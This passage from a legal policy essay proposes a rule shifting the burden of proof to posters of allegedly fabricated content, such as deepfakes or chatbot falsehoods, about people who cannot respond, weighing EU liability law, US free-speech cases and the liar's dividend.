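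If the claimant presents facts that make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect.

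A further presumption covers technically complex cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, they need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it has to explain its own product. This suits an absent claimant, because the important evidence is in the company's logs and test results. A representative with legal authority or an heir can bring the claim.

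The directive is hard to use here because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a ruined reputation or a breach of privacy on its own. If a chatbot called a man a murderer and he developed a depression that a doctor diagnosed, he might have a claim. A patient who never learned of such an accusation would suffer no psychological harm from it. The directive also wouldn't easily help Steven Grove, who received threats and lost his Facebook account.

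The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company or user had breached a relevant duty of care, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output, provided that this link was reasonably likely and the output had caused the damage. National law would have decided which harms counted, so the directive could have covered reputational injury in countries that compensate it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

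The GDPR fills part of this gap. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for distress and other non-material harm from a breach of data protection law. They must prove the breach and the harm, but the company must prove that it was not responsible for the event that caused the harm. Holmen could sue under Article 82 over ChatGPT's false murder accusations while his complaint to the regulator is pending. Someone who has not yet heard of an accusation would struggle to show distress, though they could still ask a court to have the false data erased.

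## A burden-shifting rule for an absent person

Current law puts the burden of proof on someone other than the absent person in only a few areas, such as English libel and sensitive advertisements in the EU. A more general burden-shifting rule could cover any fabrication. In a simple version, a representative would first show that the person cannot answer and that an item about them bears a sign of fabrication. The burden would then shift to whoever posted it to prove that it is genuine or that the person agreed to it, and the platform would limit its spread in the meantime.

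No legislature appears to have passed such a rule for online posts in general. A careless version would help guards hide a genuine video of a beating, so the details would matter a great deal. The table lists the main choices.

| Part of the rule | Weak version | Strong version | Suggested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Absence and proof that the item is false | Absence alone | Absence and one sign of fabrication that a reviewer can check |
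| Who must answer | Only AI companies, for their chatbots | The platform | The poster, or the AI company for its chatbot |
| What counts as an answer | Any explanation | Proof that the item is probably genuine | Some evidence of the source, or consent if the item is openly synthetic |
| Effect while waiting | A label | Removal | A label and a halt to recommendation |
| End | After a fixed number of days | Only if the poster wins | When the person can answer, with regular reviews |
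| Satire and reporting | Exempt if the poster says so | No exemption | Satire stays up with a label, and editors can vouch for footage |
| False claims | No penalty | A penalty for every mistake | A penalty for knowing or reckless falsehoods |

### The trigger

To shift the burden to the poster, the absent person's representative should have to show one sign of fabrication that a reviewer can check within an hour or two. Examples are the hotel log that contradicts the juror's video, an unaltered version of the same picture, an AI tool's watermark, or a visible error such as an officer with no head. If absence alone triggered the rule, posters would have to defend every unflattering item about a prisoner, including accurate reports of his trial. If the representative had to prove the item false, the burden would not shift. A detector's score should not be enough on its own, because detectors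 flag too many genuine videos, and neither should a relative's certainty that "he would never say that."

The representative also has to prove that the person is absent. A jail roster, a letter from a hospital ward, a judge's sequestration order or a death certificate would do. A jail may refuse to confirm that it holds someone, so a lawyer's signed statement should count too.

Some patients would still get no help. If a fake of a man in a coma has no date, no original and no visible flaw, his family may find no sign that it is fake. AI companies could help by checking on request whether their own tools made an item. This is becoming possible even for text. According to Techdirt's *deepfakes*, a collection of its articles, Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it watermarks its models' text, and Google appears to do something similar. A watermark would give the family the sign they need.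 If the company finds none, the family has learned little, and the platform should add only a neutral notice that the person cannot respond at present.

### Who has to answer

The poster is usually the best party to bear the burden, because they know where they got the item. A platform knows no more about the scene than the family does, and if refusing a claim could cost it money, it would probably restrict everything. In the United States, a state probably could not put the burden on platforms, because Section 230 would override the duty, as it did California's act on election deepfakes. California has appealed. X's lawyers argued in March 2026 that the act interfered with the editorial choices that Section 230 protects (Cahill, 2026). Congress could impose such a duty, as it did for intimate images.

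Goodyear would have courts treat likeness rights as intellectual property, which would avoid Section 230 without a new act of Congress. Platforms would then have to set up a notice-and-removal system like the one for trademarks. Courts would also weigh free speech, for which the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no exception. The representative would still have to show that the use was unlawful, so the proposal complements a shift in the burden but doesn't replace one.

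An AI company should answer for what its chatbot says, because nobody else can. If ChatGPT tells users that a man murdered his children, OpenAI should block the claim until it can produce a source.

Under the suggested rule, the platform would forward the question to the poster, who could answer without revealing their name to the claimant. Someone who copied the item could reply by naming the account they took it from, and the platform would then ask that account. A good answer from the original poster would clear all identical copies.

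The poster may be absent too. A bystander who films an arrest and uploads the video may be arrested an hour later. Someone else should then be able to answer for the poster, and the platform should not treat the poster's silence as a failure to answer. If neither the depicted person nor the poster can respond, the reviewer can only weigh the available evidence.

### What counts as an answer

A poster could show the source by sending the original file, a second recording of the same event, or an account of who filmed it and when. A signed record from a camera should normally be enough, though it is not conclusive, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. The rule cannot require a signed record, because many genuine files have none.

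Rothman argues that regulators should ask separately whether the person shown in a deepfake authorised it and whether it deceives the public. A patient might agree to an AI video of himself that viewers then take for a real recording. Consent should therefore be a sufficient answer only if the item is openly synthetic. A prisoner's own lawyer should also have to confirm his consent, because the people holding him could easily get him to sign a form.

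The rule must also say how much the poster has to show. It could shift only the duty to produce evidence, so that the burden returns to the representative once the poster gives a plausible account of the source. Or it could make the poster prove that the item is probably genuine. The lighter duty is better for recordings, because a witness may have only a compressed copy and an account of how it reached him. Some forgers will invent an account, but they will have to make a statement that someone can check.

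### While everyone waits

Suppose the juror's sister files her claim six hours after the video goes up, and the platform takes two hours to check the trigger. If views have a half-life of 12 hours, the video has had 37% of its views by then. If the poster then gets 24 hours to answer and the video stays up unchanged, it will have had 84% by the deadline. Removing the video for those 24 hours would prevent 47% of all its views. If 60% of new viewers come from recommendations, halting recommendations for the same period would prevent 28%. A label would prevent hardly any views, though it might change what viewers believe.

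A genuine video would lose the same 47% or 28% if its poster took the full 24 hours to reply, so a harsher measure increases the harm from a mistake as fast as it increases the benefit of being right. But if an honest poster sends the original from her phone within two hours and the platform lifts the halt at once, her video loses only about 4% of its audience. A forger has no original to send, so he has to stay silent or lie.

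This favours no longer recommending a video over removing it, except for sexual images, where a wrongful restriction does the public little harm. People with a direct link, such as a reporter or an investigator, could still watch a video that is no longer recommended.

### When the person can answer

The rule makes up for missing testimony, so it should end when the person can testify. After coming home, the juror would have two weeks to confirm her sister's claim or drop it. If the poster had still not answered, the juror's signed denial would keep the restriction in place. If the poster had produced some evidence, the ordinary burden would return and the juror would have to prove the video false, now with her own account as evidence.

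A long prison sentence should not mean years of restriction. A prisoner can normally send a signed statement through a lawyer, so a limit of 30 days, with an extension if the jail blocks contact, would be enough. A patient in a coma needs longer, and a reviewer could check every three months whether anything has changed. The dead can never respond, so their protection needs a fixed end, perhaps after a year. That would cover the period when a killing like Alex Pretti's is in dispute, without restricting historians afterward.

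### Satire, news and false claims

A poster who answers that an item is satire has admitted that it isn't a real recording, so the platform can leave it up with a short note saying it isn't real. This takes away the advantage of calling a forged confession a joke, because viewers learn that it is forged. Obvious cartoons and caricatures would never trigger the rule.

News reports that show a fabrication in order to expose it should be exempt, as should reports that describe the dispute fairly. A newspaper that publishes a real recording from a confidential source needs a different exception. An editor could certify, without naming the source, that the paper has checked it. Human rights groups should be able to certify footage too, because many witnesses will never meet a journalist.

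Penalties for false claims have to be credible, and those in copyright law have not been. Suppose a restriction is worth $10,000 to someone who wants to suppress a genuine video. If only one false claimant in 20 pays, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable. If an independent reviewer investigated every failed claim, and half of the liars paid as a result, the penalty would only need to exceed $20,000. Relatives who were honestly mistaken should pay nothing.

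Posters who lie about a source should face the same penalties, but those who merely cannot answer should lose only the recommendations. Rothman notes that some deepfake laws apply only to people who meant to deceive, perhaps because lawmakers fear that a stricter standard would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

### A thousand claims

A hypothetical calculation shows what shifting the burden could achieve and what it depends on. Suppose representatives make 1,000 claims, 800 about fabrications and 200 about genuine items. If representatives must prove falsity and can do so for 30% of the fabrications, 560 fabrications stay up and, by assumption, no genuine items come down.

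Now suppose that any claim requires the poster to justify the item, and that 5% of fakes and 70% of genuine items pass. Only 40 fakes stay up, but the platform restricts 60 genuine items. That is 520 fewer fakes, or 8.7 for each genuine item restricted. If 500 of the 1,000 claims are false, the ratio falls to 2.2.

These figures leave out the requirement that claimants show a sign of fabrication. Suppose they can do so for 80% of the fakes, including every fake they could have proved false, and for 20% of the genuine items. The table adds this requirement.

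| | Fakes up if representatives must prove falsity | Fakes up if posters must answer | Genuine items restricted | Fakes stopped per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 false claims, no sign needed | 560 | 40 | 60 | 8.7 |
| 500 false claims, no sign needed | 350 | 25 | 150 | 2.2 |
| 200 false claims, sign needed | 560 | 192 | 12 | 30.7 |
| 500 false claims, sign needed | 350 | 120 | 30 | 7.7 |

Requiring a sign leaves more fakes up but cuts the errors by four-fifths. With 500 false claims, the filtered rule gives nearly the same ratio as the unfiltered rule does with 200.

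Without the filter, the general formula is

fakes stopped per error = 2.17 × true claims/false claims

where 2.17 is the extra share of fakes stopped (65%) divided by the share of genuine items wrongly restricted (30%). The number of false claims would probably rise once people saw that claims worked. At nine false claims for every true one, the rule would stop 65 fakes at the cost of 270 errors.

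The average also doesn't show whose items are wrongly failed. Suppose half of the 200 genuine items come from news organisations, which pass 95% of the time, and half from ordinary witnesses, who pass 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but 55 of the 60 errors affect witnesses. Whether 8.7 is a good ratio depends on what those 55 items show. If one of them is the only video of a killing in custody, restricting it could easily do more harm than nine fakes.

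### Knowledge and delay

Supporters of the rule can point out that someone who posts a genuine recording usually knows how it was made, which the family cannot know. The poster may be able to settle the matter with one message, whereas the family might need a forensic expert and a court order. Leaving the burden on the family also rewards delay, since a forger who avoids answering for two days keeps most of the views even if he eventually loses.

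Opponents can reply that most people who share a video did not make it. Someone who received a clip in a group chat knows no more about its source than the depicted person's family does. People often pass footage from prisons and war zones through several hands to protect whoever filmed it. Letting people name the account they copied from helps with ordinary reposts, but it fails if the trail ends in a private message. Certification by a newspaper or human rights group would save some of these videos, but the rule's supporters have to accept that other genuine ones would lose their recommendations.

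### Making speakers prove their case

The main American obstacle is *Speiser v. Randall*, a 1958 U.S. Supreme Court decision. California offered veterans a property tax exemption, but only if they declared that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Several refused. A veteran whose claim the tax assessor rejected had to prove that he was not such an advocate. The Court held that placing this burden on the veteran violated due process, even if the state could lawfully deny the exemption to actual advocates.

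Justice William Brennan reasoned that every fact-finding process makes mistakes, and that the burden of proof determines which side suffers from them. A speaker who has to prove that his speech is lawful "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than if the state had to prove it unlawful, so he will leave some lawful things unsaid. A bystander with a video of a violent arrest might likewise keep it to herself if she expected to have to defend it.

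The same opinion gives the rule's supporters a partial answer. Brennan accepted that a defendant may sometimes have to produce evidence, either once the state has proved enough to make that fair, or where the defendant has better "opportunities for knowledge" and the shift would not be oppressive. The trigger supplies a first showing, and the poster normally knows the source. The poster also has to say where a recording came from, whereas the veterans had to prove that they did not advocate something.

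The restriction may be unconstitutional even if it is mild. The veterans risked only a tax exemption, and the court still treated its loss as a penalty for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected, and allowed only a brief restraint before a prompt ruling by a judge. An American statute would therefore be safest if it shifted only the duty to produce evidence, kept the halt to a few days and gave posters a quick hearing. A platform could adopt the stronger version as its own policy, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies.

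### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement, marked as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned it and in September signed two California acts against election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

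A court struck down one act, the platform law AB 2655, under Section 230. The other, AB 2839, let people sue whoever posted a deceptive election fake. On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025). He agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but found the act much broader than that interest required.

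Several of Mendez's objections to AB 2839 would also apply to a careless rule for absent people. The law let any recipient of a fake sue, even over a repost, which he thought would invite malicious lawsuits. He suggested that the state could limit claims to candidates actually harmed by false speech. The proposed rule is narrower still, because only the depicted person's representative could invoke it.

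AB 2839 also punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. A rule for absent people should therefore cover flattering fakes too. This would be right anyway, because a forged video of a prisoner praising his guards could harm him. Mendez also found the act too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered Kohls's video. A sign of fabrication that a reviewer can check is a clearer test than likely harm to a candidate's electoral prospects.

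The satire exception needs the most care. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a disclaimer, which would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". A small note beside the post, added only after a complaint, is less intrusive, but a court might still object if the state compels it.

Mendez preferred counter-speech, in which people answer false speech with more speech. He cited evidence that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes and Grok already work at scale. This is the weakest part of the ruling when applied to absent people, because counter-speech requires someone who knows the truth to say so, and an absent person can't. Notes usually arrive after most of the views, and Grok generated the invented face that led strangers to Steven Grove. Mendez was judging a law about politicians, who can nearly always reply, so a court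 might distinguish a narrow rule for people who can't.

The injunction protects only the plaintiffs named in the case, but other judges share Mendez's doubts. In September 2026, Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled on First Amendment grounds for a political committee accused of violating a new election deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

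### The liar's dividend

A rule that makes fabrication easier to allege also increases the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. In one case that later researchers collected, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed real images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos".

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about one of four real scandals involving politicians or, in two of the experiments, watched a video of one. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally.

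Against text reports, both versions raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a simple denial. Against video they mostly failed, although the appeal to supporters had some effect in one experiment. The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media. In a further test, a fact-check removed the politician's gain.

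The failure against video is reassuring, because genuine footage is what prisoners and victims of abuse most need to protect. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and viewers who have since seen many convincing fakes may doubt real videos more readily. A formal label would probably also be more persuasive than a politician's denial, since Clark and Lewandowsky's false warning did work against a genuine video.

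The rule can reduce this danger if it excludes officials who are free to speak, whatever they say about a recording. When a claim fails, the platform should also show that result beside the item, like a fact-check. Then, if a guard persuaded someone to file a false claim and it failed, the video would become more credible.

Absent people can also be harmed when others doubt genuine recordings. Schiff and colleagues mention a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who was recovering abroad from a stroke. His government was trying to show that he was in good health, but an allegation that the video was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed coup.

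### When the jailer makes the claim

A jail could try to invoke the rule. Suppose a prisoner's video of a beating reaches social media. The jail files a claim in the prisoner's name, proves his absence from its own roster, and produces a log that puts him in another cell that night. The claim meets every condition for triggering the rule, and the jail created all of the evidence. A nursing home could do the same to a patient.

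The rule therefore has to exclude custodians as representatives. If a recording shows the conduct of guards or staff, their institution's records should not count as a sign of fabrication either. The same log may still help the man with the forged confession, because his video doesn't show misconduct by the jail's staff, and they have no reason to falsify the log for his benefit.

Some people who post genuine footage from custody can answer a claim of fabrication more easily than others. In December 2024 guards at Marcy Correctional Facility in New York beat Robert Brooks, a prisoner, who died the next day. Their body cameras recorded the beating, and the state's attorney general, who released the video, could have answered any such claim immediately. A prisoner who had recorded it on a smuggled phone might have been punished for having the phone, so he would have had good reason not to name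 himself. His best protection would have been for a newspaper to certify the footage.

Opponents can fairly reply that a government can remove such exclusions later. In a country where officials control the courts, a duty to explain where prison footage came from would help the police find whoever filmed it. This is a strong reason not to recommend the rule everywhere. The rule is safest where independent judges can review each restriction and the claimant and the government never learn the source's name.

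### The rule in the four situations

Nekima Levy Armstrong's case suits the rule well. Her husband could have proved her detention from news of the arrest, and Kristi Noem's unaltered photograph was an obvious sign of fabrication. The White House would then have had to answer. Its official defended the picture as a meme, which would have counted as a concession that it wasn't authentic, and X would have labelled it that day instead of within a week. A state might be unable to enforce the rule against the federal government, but X could have applied it as its own policy. The speed at which posts are viewed would still have limited the benefit. If her husband had filed after three hours and X had taken two hours to check, a post with the median tweet's half-life would already have had 93% of its views.

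The fictional man in jail would do better, because restricting the video could still keep it from future jurors. The jail records are his sign of fabrication and the poster has no original to offer, so the platform would stop recommending the video. His lawyer could collect a signed denial within the 30 days.

The rule would not have been triggered in Sanchi's case, because nobody knew there was a real person to represent. One variant would let any viewer ask a large account to show that the person it depicts either consented or does not exist. Asked to show that the woman did not exist, the owner of the Babydoll Archi account could have answered only by lying or by producing the photographs he had used as source material. Limiting the variant to accounts with more than, say, 100,000 followers would cover Babydoll Archi and exempt ordinary users. It would still burden many people who run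 accounts for harmless invented characters, though they could answer once with records of how they made them.

In Alex Pretti's case, the watermark and the bystanders' videos would have given his parents a strong claim. To rebut it, the posters would have had to produce the unenhanced frame, which would have exposed the alteration. The retired general could only have named the account he copied the image from. Because the image was on four platforms, a shared register of results would have spared the family four separate claims.

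Steven Grove's difficulty was reaching enough people, which is hard to define as absence because most people have small audiences. If the rule covered everyone with fewer followers than their accuser, almost anybody could invoke it against a popular newspaper. It should therefore not cover him in general, even though his accusers could not have produced a source linking his name to the invented face. There is a case for an exception on Meta's own service, because Meta had removed his personal account. A platform that has shut someone out should treat that person as absent on its service until it lets them back in.
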